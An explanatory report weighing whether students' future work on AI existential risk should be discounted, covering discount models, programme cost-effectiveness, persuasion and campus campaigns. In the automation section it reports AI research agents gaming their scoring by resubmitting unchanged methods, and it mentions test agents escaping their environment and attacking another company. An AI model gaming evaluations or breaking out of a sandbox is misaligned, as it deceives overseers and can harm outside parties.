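# Does student work on existential risk count for less because its impact comes later?

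## What it means to discount a student's future contribution

Most students who want to reduce existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential) will do their main work years from now, after their training. A second-year undergraduate who wants to become a researcher in the field, for example, would finish her first degree and then a doctorate in about eight years, around 2034. Discounting her contribution means counting the work she will do then for less than the same work done today. She makes this kind of judgement when she chooses between a long training and an early job, as does a funder choosing between a university group and a team of experienced researchers.

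Eight years could matter because many people who work on existential risk expect the largest part of it to come from artificial intelligence (AI), possibly within a few years. This worried an undergraduate in the class of 2028, who wrote in the forum post *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI development* that they wanted to help with AI safety, could not finish a doctorate before 2031, and were thinking of dropping out of college.

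The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, according to the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, and his definition covers permanent and drastic damage to humanity's prospects as well as extinction. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only with the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe is dying out early.

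Transformative AI is AI that could take over the world if misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), or that greatly speeds up scientific and technological progress. This loose definition follows the philosopher Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay from the research organisation Forethought. He chose this threshold because it is the one that matters for planning. People mostly want their plans to produce results before AI reaches it, and events are likely to disrupt plans that mature afterwards.

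A person's timelines are a probability distribution over the year in which transformative AI arrives. Timelines are "short" when most of the probability lies within a few years. People often quote a single date, which leaves out their uncertainty. Ord's median is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a somewhat different threshold, AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His median is 2030, but he gives a 10% chance that it takes more than 25 years. The undergraduate would finish her doctorate about four years before Ord's median year and about four years after Kokotajlo's.

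Lag is the time between effort spent on or by a student and the first useful work that results. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with an action and what would have happened without it. An undergraduate who joins a research group has little counterfactual impact there if an equally good candidate would have filled her place, however good her papers are.

### What students do, and how soon it pays off

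Students learn, assist with research, organise groups, campaign, and persuade other people to change careers. The delay before these activities have an impact varies so much that "student work" is hardly a single category.

Learning takes longer to have an effect than other kinds of work. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord classed education as self-improvement, which he thought people should do early because they then have more years in which to use the skills. That argument assumes they will have those years. *College life with short AGI timelines*, by a recent Harvard graduate, considers what happens if they don't. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a vaguer term for AI with roughly human-level abilities.) Over a 40-year career, the benefits of a hard course far outweigh the time it takes, but if the career will last less than ten years, each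 hard course uses up whole percentage points of the productive time left. So the writer avoided time-consuming courses unless they were obviously useful, and designed a special major to free more hours. The writer later regretted having skipped some advanced statistics. The writer's median estimate for AGI was 20 years away at the start of college and 3 years away in the final year, and it has since gone back up to 5.

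The same student spent the saved hours on AI safety research supervised by graduate students, part-time work in the field, and field-building, which means increasing the number or quality of people in a field. Research assistance can produce something useful within months, though a beginner's first project is usually modest.

Organising a group falls in between. A reading group helps nobody outside the room on the day it meets, but it may bring someone into the field a year later. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says a university group can bring far more students into AI safety than would otherwise come, though it may soon collapse if its organisers are weak. Sometimes the wait is short. In *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, Khire, yix and colleagues (2026) report that at least 15 members of their student group found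 roles in AI safety in one academic year, which they call an outlier. Groups also do work that isn't meant to train anyone. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, an earlier account from Georgia Tech, describes a talk against releasing the most advanced models openly and a panel at a computing conference of about 250 people.

Any effect campaigning has is immediate. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* (2025), a guide for organisers, suggests that students answer government requests for comment, write opinion pieces and gather signatures for open letters. Student groups have already helped get professors to sign a public statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. A comment on a draft rule has to arrive before the consultation closes, so nothing its author learns afterwards can improve it.

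Persuasion is unusual because the delay before it has an impact depends on the person persuaded. The Harvard graduate counts a quick message telling a friend to apply to MATS, a research training fellowship in AI safety, among the most impactful ten seconds of their life. An experienced engineer who changes career after such a message might be useful within months, while a first-year student would need about as long as any other first-year student. In his 2014 essay, Ord treats persuasion as part of movement building and guesses that an early hour of it could well yield a hundred hours of other people's work, which would also come later.

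### Four reasons to value later work less

One possible reason is a pure preference for the present, the view that a benefit is worth less simply because it comes later. Almost all philosophers who have written on the question reject this view where people's welfare is concerned. Economists have argued over it at length, and Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, surveys their debate with attention to its ethical foundations. The dispute hardly matters for students. If a catastrophe would strike in 2040, a year of research in 2028 and a year of research in 2036 both deliver their benefit in 2040, by helping to prevent it. Someone with a strong preference for the present would care less about preventing a catastrophe in 2040 than one in 2030, but that preference would give them no reason to rank the earlier year of research above the later one.

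The other three reasons do apply to students. One is that the danger may arrive before the work is done. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, includes this risk in a discount rate, along with the chance that unforeseen events ruin long preparations. This discount concerns whether the work will be in time, not how much the future matters morally.

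Neglect is another reason to discount later work. Fewer people work on the problem today than probably will in ten years, and an extra person usually adds more to a small effort than to a large one. Cotton-Barratt argues that only people working now can do anything about a danger that comes early, while many others will have the chance to work on one that comes late. Neglect matters separately from the chance of being too late. Even if the danger were certain not to arrive before 2050, a year of work might still do more good now than in 2034, because fewer people would be working on the problem.

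Finally, the student may leave the field. Over eight years, someone who chose it at nineteen or twenty may find other interests, a better-paid job, or reasons to think she was wrong. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) says that a movement may fizzle out, drift in its values or lose its resources, and suggests subtracting these risks from its expected growth. Similarly, one can multiply a student's expected work by the chance that she will still be in the field to do it.

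### A formula for the comparison

All three reasons fit into one sum:

Value = Σ p(T) × L(T) × W(T), added up over every possible arrival year T

To use it, we multiply three numbers for each year in which the danger might arrive: the probability that it arrives that year (p), the amount that one unit of useful work would lower the risk in that case (L, for leverage), and the number of extra units that the effort would have produced by then (W). We then add up the results for all the years.

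Cotton-Barratt wrote the value of a small amount of extra work on a problem as the probability of facing the problem times the probability that the extra work solves it. Forethought's research note multiplies the probability of each timeline by the expected impact of a strategy on that timeline, and calls that expected impact "leverage". This report uses "leverage" only for the expected impact of one unit of work and uses W for the amount of work, because most of what sets students apart is how much work they will have done by a given date.

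**p(T)** is a person's timelines, written as a probability for each year. The probabilities need not add up to one, since the danger may never come or another catastrophe may come first. They describe the world rather than the student, so two people who disagree only about p will disagree about every slow project, from a doctorate to a book.

The argument from neglect concerns **L(T)**, the leverage term. Nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred, so Cotton-Barratt expects the chance of solving it to rise roughly with the logarithm of the total work done. The slope of a logarithm at x is 1/x, so once the total is x, the value of one more unit of work is proportional to 1/x. If the field will have done ten times as much work by 2045 as by 2028, an extra unit is worth a tenth as much if the danger comes in 2045 as if it comes in 2028. But other factors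 could raise the value of later work. For example, Forethought's note points out that people will understand the problem better on longer timelines, so each unit may be better spent. It is therefore debatable whether leverage falls with time, and how fast.

The student affects the estimate through **W(T)**. Suppose the undergraduate did nothing useful before her doctorate. Her W would be zero for every arrival year up to 2034, about one year of work for 2035 and about six for 2040, all multiplied by the chance that she stays in the field. This is why Forethought, in its note, judges outreach to high-school and college students much less valuable if fully automated AI research arrives by 2027 than if it arrives by 2035 or 2045. If she also runs a group or assists a researcher, W rises above zero immediately. Only extra work counts, so we have to subtract whatever would have happened without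 the effort, which is often the hardest part of the estimate.

Work done later can also be more useful. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help, a problem Ord called nearsightedness in a 2014 essay. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, because it might address the wrong risk, or the right risk in the wrong way. He assumed that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years ahead, and the effect shrinks as the danger gets closer.

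L and W can also offset each other. In one of Cotton-Barratt's models, if extra work today raises the total work done so far on a problem by 1%, the total stays 1% higher permanently, because work attracts more work. W then grows at the same rate as the field while L shrinks at that rate, so their product is the same for every arrival year. He calls the assumptions probably unrealistic, but a student group that made the field grow would come closer to this pattern than a lone researcher would.

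The sum gives no credit for work that matures after the danger arrives, which is slightly too strict, since a slow transition might leave people time to act. It also treats p as fixed. A student campaign that helped to delay transformative AI would move probability from early years to later ones, and part of its value would come from that shift. Taking a further percentage off the result "because timelines are short" would count short timelines twice, because the sum already includes the arrival years for which W is zero.

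The case for a steep discount is mostly a claim about p and W together, that much of the probability falls in years before students will have produced anything. The guide for organisers makes this case. It predicts that human safety researchers will be largely obsolete once AI can do 99% of remote jobs, concludes that "fieldbuilding is on a deadline", and tells groups to favour people who could have a meaningful impact within two to three years. Those who answer that students already make a difference can accept the same timelines. They claim only that W is above zero in the early years, because students can message a friend or send a comment to a regulator before they graduate. The strength of that claim depends on their estimate of what would have happened anyway.

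The view that later work keeps most of its value rests mainly on p. If nobody can predict the arrival date precisely, a good share of the probability lies beyond 2034, when the undergraduate's W could be large. Ord holds this view, and in *Broad Timelines* he lists a doctorate and the training of promising students among the projects that can produce large benefits after some years. On L, he concedes that today's neglect gives direct work an extra multiplier, which he thinks in some cases matters more than the chance of being too late.

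## The case for a steep discount: students will contribute too late

People who discount student work steeply argue that students need years of training before they can do useful research, and that human research will lose most of its value once AI can do it. Until then, they argue, early work is worth more than late work because so few people are doing it. They conclude that effort should go to people who can contribute within two or three years.

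Josh Thorsteinson applied this reasoning to student groups in *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups*, using ideas he collected at a workshop for organisers in Berkeley in January 2025. He took his deadline from two forecasters. In November 2023, Ajeya Cotra's median estimate was that AI would be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs in 13 years. In January 2025, she wrote that progress on tasks that take human experts several hours was almost twice as fast as she had expected. Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI would reach the same threshold between 2025 and 2027. His median is now 2030, for a slightly different threshold, so a group that starts today has at least as much time as Thorsteinson thought groups had when he wrote.

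Thorsteinson advises groups to start with graduate students and professors. He tells organisers to send relevant papers to graduate students who already have the skills, and to visit the office hours of professors who don't answer emails. He prefers selective courses for highly skilled participants to open ones, and small gatherings to large events. He suggests that students who have technical skills but couldn't contribute to technical research within three years consider AI governance (the rules and institutions that control AI), which has less earlier work to catch up on. He also advises organisers who already do impactful research not to give it up to run a group, since the most impactful careers to come out of these groups have often been the organisers' own.

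He doesn't treat the deadline as certain, though. He wants every group to have a succession plan, partly because timelines could be longer than people think and because finding a successor is much easier than reviving a group that has shut down.

One reader replied that Thorsteinson was overstating the advantage of graduate students. In this reader's view, much of the field's best research has come from relative newcomers, and over a two-year window an undergraduate will often be the better bet. If so, the premise about years of training is too strong for at least some students. Another reader regretted much of the time they had spent starting an AI safety club in college, because their later direct work had significantly more impact than their field-building. That reply supports the advice to organisers, but it also implies that undergraduates have better options than waiting.

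### Preparing for the danger that comes early

Cotton-Barratt tried to put numbers on the premise about neglect in 2015. He compared a unit of safety work aimed at AI that comes "soon", within 20 years, with a unit aimed at AI that comes in the 50 years after that. Almost everyone then thought the later period much more likely. To see whether that settled the matter, he multiplied three ratios:

Value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (probability of soon ÷ probability of later) × (relevance of today's work to soon ÷ its relevance to later) × (total work done if later ÷ total work done if soon)

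The last ratio is there because of diminishing returns: extra work adds less to a problem that will get more work in total.

Cotton-Barratt took his estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. Their median answers were that AI was about a fifth as likely to come soon as later (0.22), that current work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, and that the later problem would get ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so extra work on the early case was worth about three times as much as extra work on the later one.

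His other model, in which work attracts more work, favored the later problem instead. Its third ratio compares how much work people have already done on each problem, and the median answer was that the later one had received three times as much. The result is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later problem is worth about 1.5 times as much as work on the early one. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models and that neither kind of work was several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other.

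These estimates rest on only eight guesses at the first number and five at each of the others. In the first model, using the lowest answer to every question gives a ratio of about 0.12, and using the highest gives about 150. The first number, 0.22, is also out of date for anyone with short timelines. Someone who thinks AI is as likely to arrive before 2035 as in the following 50 years would replace it with 1. If the other estimates stayed the same, preparing for the early case would then come out ahead by 15 to 1 in the first model and 3 to 1 in the second.

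Even so, the argument doesn't support a limit of two or three years. Cotton-Barratt uses "soon" to mean by 2035, so the second-year undergraduate who finishes her doctorate in 2034 would be just in time. The tighter limit comes only from the forecasts Thorsteinson used. The model in which work attracts more work also favours growing the field, which is much of what student groups are for.

Cotton-Barratt also suspected that people avoid preparing for early arrival because they hate looking silly. If early arrival is unlikely, years spent preparing for it will probably look pointless in hindsight.

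In 2025, 80,000 Hours turned most of its effort towards AGI. It thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, which most of its staff would not have predicted five years earlier, and it wanted to help people influence the technology before governments and companies had settled the laws and norms around it. It stopped investigating most careers unrelated to AI and suggested that other people consider aiming for results sooner in their own work. It described the change as a bet that might fail, and said that not everyone trying to have an impact should work on AI.

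One critic worried that promising people would find it harder to enter other fields, and argued that if transformative AI is five years away, experts on nuclear risk and pandemics need to be doing their best work now. 80,000 Hours largely agreed about the experts. Like Thorsteinson, the critic here prioritizes people who already have the skills over people who would have to acquire them.

### Is AI making human researchers obsolete?

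Thorsteinson bases his deadline on the assumption that human research will stop mattering much once AI can do it. This was a prediction when he wrote, but there is now some evidence for it, much of it from companies describing their own systems.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher several days. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher that can set its own research questions by March 2028. If it meets that date, the second-year undergraduate will still be more than a year away from her first degree.

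The 3.1 figure measures effort, not how much useful research came out. Much of the work was coding, running evaluations, fixing infrastructure and monitoring experiments, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, and people still decided what needed doing. We therefore can't infer from the ratio how many researchers the agents could replace.

Anthropic, another leading AI company, published similar figures in *When AI builds itself* (2026). It cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. Anthropic also says that its model Claude writes 80% of the company's code. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* explains that human review has become the constraint as Claude produces more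 code. This probably makes an hour of a good reviewer's time worth more. Automating part of a job can raise the value of the part that people still do, so human research might gain value for a while before losing it.

METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found some of this self-reporting weak. It reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the staff survey in it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the sample size and to the wording and coarseness of the questions, and said its own earlier research had shown that calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. If METR is right about that, students could be too late to contribute even while human researchers still have plenty to do.

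*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment that gave AI agents and safety researchers the same problems. It covered ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. A method scored above zero only if it improved the model on all three to five benchmarks, and it was disqualified if it significantly reduced the model's general ability.

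For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the human ideas closed 20% on average, though Anthropic says the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

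Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Both sets did about equally well. This is perhaps the worst result for someone planning a long period of training, because it suggests that agents may not need an experienced person to tell them where to start on problems like these.

The contest between agents and people was uneven because the agents could revise their methods many times and the researchers could not. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards. Chen and colleagues therefore don't call it a direct comparison. They see it as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them. They add that their volunteers may not represent the strongest researchers. The agents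 also cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get another chance at a high score. The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which is fair because every failure in the study already had a benchmark.

Much alignment research has no such benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that it includes important tasks on which people cannot easily tell good work from bad. Even if no AI were trying to sabotage the work, automated researchers could then produce a convincing case that a new system is safe, with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. After an earlier experiment on using weak models to supervise stronger ones, researchers at Anthropic concluded that the main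 bottleneck was shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

So the premise is most plausible for well-specified work that a test can grade. Supervisors also tend to give this kind of work to beginners. OpenAI describes its research intern's work as "well-defined research tasks under human direction", which would also describe an undergraduate's first summer project. Agents may therefore take over the work a student could do in the next few years sooner than the work she could do after a doctorate. They could also shorten her training by letting her run experiments that once needed a team. But it isn't obvious how she would learn to judge research if nobody needed her to do the simpler parts of it.

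### What a 20% discount does to a career

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, published by the Center for AI Safety in 2023, quantifies how much delay reduces the value of research. Its model estimates how much technical safety research a programme produces for its cost, measured in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is 2,000 hours of research, done now, by a research scientist of average ability in the machine-learning community who is at peak productivity. The topic has to be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making models resist inputs designed to fool them.

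The modellers convert all other research into this unit. A professor's year counts as 10 scientist-years, and an engineer's or doctoral student's year as 0.1. Research on trojans (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) counts as 10 times as relevant as adversarial robustness, and some AI research counts as having no relevance at all. For one participant, the total over a career is:

QARYs = E × A × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) × r(t) × q(t) × d(t) × s(t) dt

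E is the scientist-equivalence of the person's role and A is their ability. Inside the integral, t is the number of years from now, h is the share of a full research year that the person works, r is the relevance of the topic, q is productivity compared with the person's peak, d is the time discount, and s is the probability that the person is still in the AI field. The modellers calculate this with and without the programme, then sum the difference over all participants to get the programme's benefit.

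Their simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. It moves them from irrelevant topics to adversarial robustness, which they work on from graduation in year 2 until year 60. With no discounting, each contributes 0.02 × 58, or 1.16 QARYs, for a total of 11.6. If the only change is a 20% annual discount, the 58 years count for less than three, and the total drops to about 0.6.

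The research discount rate is the percentage by which a year of research starting next year is worth less than one starting now. At 20%, each year of delay multiplies the value by 0.8. An undergraduate entering her third year needs about eight years to finish a doctorate. A year of research then would be worth 0.8⁸, or 0.17, of a year now, so it would take about six to match one now. Someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year would multiply by 1.2 instead and value that same later year at 1.2⁸, or 4.3, years now, which is about 26 times as much.

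If the undergraduate finishes her doctorate in eight years and then does research for 40 years, a 20% discount rate makes her whole career worth about nine months of the same research done today.

The modellers based the 20% rate mainly on how neglected the field is. They write that machine learning research topics often grow exponentially at first, so early researchers can influence the field's direction. They suppose that if mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network) had started a year earlier, it would now have 20% more researchers. They consider even a 30% rate plausible, and mention shorter timelines only as a reason to raise the rate.

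Cotton-Barratt used neglect as a reason to give extra weight to worlds in which the danger comes early. The Center instead gives extra weight to early research, regardless of when the danger comes, because early researchers attract and steer later ones. The interpretability example is about starting a new topic a year sooner, but a student who becomes the 301st person in an existing field will usually have much less effect on its growth.

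The modellers acknowledge that others might prefer later research, because the most useful work may require more advanced models and better concepts. They reply that AGI will probably come from deep learning, so researchers can already study relevant models, and that benchmarks and evaluations should remain useful even if AI designs change.

The discount enters the estimates in the last step. The Center's example is a well-funded, intensive student group at a top university, a composite of several real ones, with a budget of $350,000. Counting only costs and participants gave 180 QARYs. Adding the chances of reaching different research jobs lowered this to 170, and adding ability and the relevance of topics raised it to 980. The last step cut it to 50, but that step combines changes in productivity, the chance of leaving the field and the time discount, so lateness alone doesn't explain the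 fall.

The estimates for other programmes are below, with the Center's companion figures for a safety workshop at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Atlas was a ten-day programme with scholarships for high-school students, and MLSS was a summer course on machine-learning safety for undergraduates.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs before the last step | QARYs after it | QARYs per $1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
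| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 3,100 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS | $330,000 | 340 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 980 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 900 | 17 | 340 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 5,200 | 360 | 3,300 |

Atlas lost the most in the last step, a factor of about 70, because its participants were the youngest. The student group lost a factor of about 20, the least of any student programme, because some of its members were doctoral students who would start research soon. The group ranks first among the student programmes at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones. This fits Thorsteinson's advice to start with graduate students.

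The table gives less support to the idea that a steep discount makes students a poor investment. Even after the cut, the group's 140 QARYs per $1M are close to the Center's estimate of 170 for paying an exceptional scientist to work on trojans for a year, and well above its estimate of 35 for funding an exceptional doctoral student for five years. The NeurIPS workshop beats the student group by a factor of 24, but it was already ahead by a factor of 17 before the last step. Most of its advantage comes from reaching many working researchers cheaply.

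The modellers call the assumptions behind these numbers first-pass guesses. They say that most came second-hand after "a short moment of thought", and that they then adjusted them for consistency. They had not discussed the values for Atlas with its main organisers, who were too busy. Because the model covers only technical research, a student who goes into policy adds nothing to a programme's total. The model may also miss how programmes help one another, as when a course supplies members to a group. The modellers wanted the results to support decisions without determining them.

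Readers questioned the inputs. One asked which came from evidence such as feedback surveys and which from the Center's own views. Another couldn't see how one year of funding for a scientist could be worth 84 research years. The modellers answered that they had assumed a person ten times as able as average working on a topic ten times as relevant, which gives 100, and that adjusting for discounting and productivity reduced this to 84. A third reader found the ability settings at 1 in the code and asked where the factor of ten came from. Someone also asked whether the Center still relied on the approach. No revised version seems to have followed.

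The guesses about relevance affect the estimate even more than the discount rate does. The modellers say that switching between two plausible views about which topics are worth studying could change a programme's estimated benefit a thousandfold, whereas eight years of delay at a 20% discount rate reduces the value of a year's research by a factor of six.

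## The case that students already make a difference

The Center's estimates count research, most of which happens years after graduation. They leave out the student who persuades a professor to change fields, or who helps pass a law before graduating. People who think students already make a difference often have cases like these in mind.

### Getting other people to change careers

Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate, sent a friend a ten-second message telling them to apply to MATS. He rates those seconds very highly, and it's easy to see why. If such a message has a one-in-a-thousand chance of adding a year of research (about 2,000 hours) that nobody would otherwise have done, it is worth two hours of research on average.

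The phrase "that nobody would otherwise have done" is doubtful. By the time Jurković graduated, more than 100 students in Boston were considering work on AI safety, and someone with friends among them would probably have heard of MATS eventually. He thinks having someone to talk to often makes people much more likely to apply. The same message might matter more at a university where nobody else would have sent it.

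Matt Wage made a much more ambitious claim for persuasion in 2012. He called it the haste consideration, in a post for 80,000 Hours, and addressed it to effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can. He asked them to compare two worlds:

1. You do nothing altruistic for two years, then spend the rest of your life improving the world as much as you can.
2. You spend those two years persuading people, and win over one person who is at least as effective as you are and who would otherwise have done nothing altruistic. After that you do nothing more.

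In the second world, your recruit does at least as much good as you would have done in the first, so two years of persuasion are worth at least as much as the whole career that would have followed. This holds even if you would have gone on to persuade ten people in the first world, because a recruit as effective as you would do something at least as good. Wage concluded that the next two years may well matter more than all the later ones, and that years of study without any altruistic work are a major drawback of a career. The haste consideration is therefore itself a reason to discount later work. It favours students only if they use their time at university to persuade people.

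The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the assumptions are very generous. The two years are Wage's guess at how long most people would need if they were strategic. If everyone managed it and kept going, the number of persuaders would double every two years, growing from one to more than a million in 40 years. Persuasion must therefore get harder as the most receptive people join. Two years might still be realistic at a university where nobody has tried, but probably not for an additional organiser in Boston.

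Recruits may be less effective than the person who persuaded them. Somebody also has to do the work eventually. If every recruit just persuaded a successor and then retired, nobody would ever reduce a risk.

Short timelines weaken the argument further. Take a student who can already do useful research, and compare doing it full-time with spending two years on persuasion, after which both she and her recruit do research until the danger arrives:

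| Situation | Years of research without persuasion | Years of research with persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Danger in 40 years | 40 | 76 |
| Danger in 5 years | 5 | 6 |
| Danger in 5 years, recruit trains for a year first | 5 | 5 |
| Danger in 5 years, recruit half as effective | 5 | 4.5 |

With 40 years left, persuasion nearly doubles the total. With five years left, a single year of training for the recruit wipes out the gain. Persuasion then has to be very quick, like Jurković's message, or has to reach people who are already trained. (A student who can't yet do useful research gives up only study time, so persuasion costs her less.)

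One critic of the haste consideration argued that organisations lack the management and logistics to absorb people as fast as others can recruit them. A reader replied that this shortage is a reason for people with those skills to hurry.

On the Center's weights, professors are the most valuable people a student could persuade, since a year of a professor's work counts as much as a hundred years of a doctoral student's. Many professors may not have heard the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, many of whom knew little about the core concepts of AI safety. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) The experts who knew least were the least worried. Explaining the concepts might worry them, but they may also know little because they aren't worried and so have little reason to read about safety.

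Convincing a professor that AI safety matters may not be enough to change what they work on. One tenured political scientist wrote that he thought AI safety was massively important but was still working on the questions that had always interested him. He had no idea how someone like him could contribute, and asked readers to send him a research question. A student who knows the field could answer a request like that in an afternoon.

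### Open letters, consultations and new laws

Some student groups have asked professors to sign a statement rather than change careers. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement from 2023 calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The few signatures that students collected probably added little by comparison.

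Government consultations have fewer participants, so one good response might count for more. Thorsteinson advises students to treat a response as a research project on one to three narrow questions, ideally with a professor supervising. He gives no example of a student's response changing a rule. He also recommends responding as a way to find out whether policy work suits them, a benefit that comes later.

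The best documented success is in legislation. Sneha Revanur founded Encode in July 2020, while in high school. Her interest began with an article about racial bias in software used by the criminal justice system, according to The Williams Record's *Sneha Revanur ’26, founder of Encode Justice, advocates for youth voice*. By the time she was at Williams College, the organisation had 600 students in 40 countries and was lobbying Congress and the White House to include young people in decisions about AI.

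In 2025 Encode was one of three groups sponsoring SB 53, a California bill on the most powerful AI models. The state Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "light-touch" in *SB 53* (2025). It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, without setting standards for them to meet, and it protects employees who report dangers. It became law that September, around when Revanur's original classmates were starting their final year. Encode says it also helped pass New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law requiring outside audits, and that it built the coalition that defeated a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. In a September 2026 release, the California State Senate described the three state laws as the first AI safety laws in the country.

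This is strong evidence that a student can start something important, but weaker evidence about what students achieve while they are students. Encode is now a professional team of ten, including a general counsel and several policy advisers. SB 53 had two other sponsors and followed the recommendations of a working group that the governor had convened, so dividing the credit is hard. The law also came five years and two months after Encode was founded. A student who founded a similar organisation today and needed as long would see her first such law around the end of 2031, after Kokotajlo's median year for AI that matches top experts. Joining an existing campaign would be faster.

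### Whether other students are convinced

Campaigns on campus also depend on other students taking the danger seriously. In spring and summer 2026, an instructor at an American public university taught the arguments for catastrophic AI risk in courses on global politics. The students did readings and heard lectures on the subject, and nearly finished a project with an AI coding agent. Most still thought that AI could not "go rogue", believing it has no desires and does only what people tell it. They saw talk of extinction as a distraction from job losses and environmental damage.

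The instructor told the summer class how AI agents in an OpenAI hacking test had escaped their test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. The students replied, in effect, that OpenAI had told a model to hack and it had hacked.

Nearly all of the instructor's students would have welcomed a pause in AI, but none because of catastrophic risk. They wanted a pause in deployment so that people could adjust their careers, and were content for companies to keep training more capable models. That is roughly the opposite of what most safety campaigners want. When the instructor pressed them, they were happy to pause training too, but again to protect jobs. A teacher at another state university had somewhat more success, convincing some students of the arguments for existential risk, though many remained sceptical. Both reports are impressions from classroom discussion. The first instructor's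 students were overwhelmingly non-technical, but they had heard the arguments properly, so ignorance doesn't explain their doubts.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives a more hopeful picture. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about his book on AI and extinction, then answered counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and questions from the audience. Of the 89 people who completed surveys before and after, a third raised their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad, and 7% lowered it. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it.

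However, only four of the 89 were undergraduates, and everyone had chosen to attend. Their median estimate was already about 50% when they arrived. The second survey came straight after the event, so nobody knows whether the change lasted or led anyone to act. *Students asked to defend AGI danger update in favor of AGI riskiness* discusses an older classroom exercise that produced a similar shift after three sessions. A critic replied that a competent professor who believes in a threat could make undergraduates more worried about almost anything, and asked for a control group.

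Students may be harder to persuade than the general public. Kestin and Soares cite a 2024 survey in which about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. In a national poll a year earlier, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement.

Recent student protests fit the teachers' reports better than the Harvard survey. In October 2026 students joined a national walkout, expected to take place at more than 50 locations, to demand a freeze on new AI development. Students at Florida A&M University were mainly worried about surveillance and jobs, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause*. An organiser in Boston wanted the freeze to last until there were stronger safety measures and public oversight, according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026). The New York Times found that much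 of the opposition on campuses concerned the environment and war, while art students defended human creativity and law students raised copyright, according to a Swedish summary, Omni's *Motståndsrörelsen mot AI växer på USA:s universitet*. But *Youth-led AI safety group demands protections for young users* (Gold, 2026) describes a group that lists preventing catastrophic risk among its top goals, together with protection against digital fakes.

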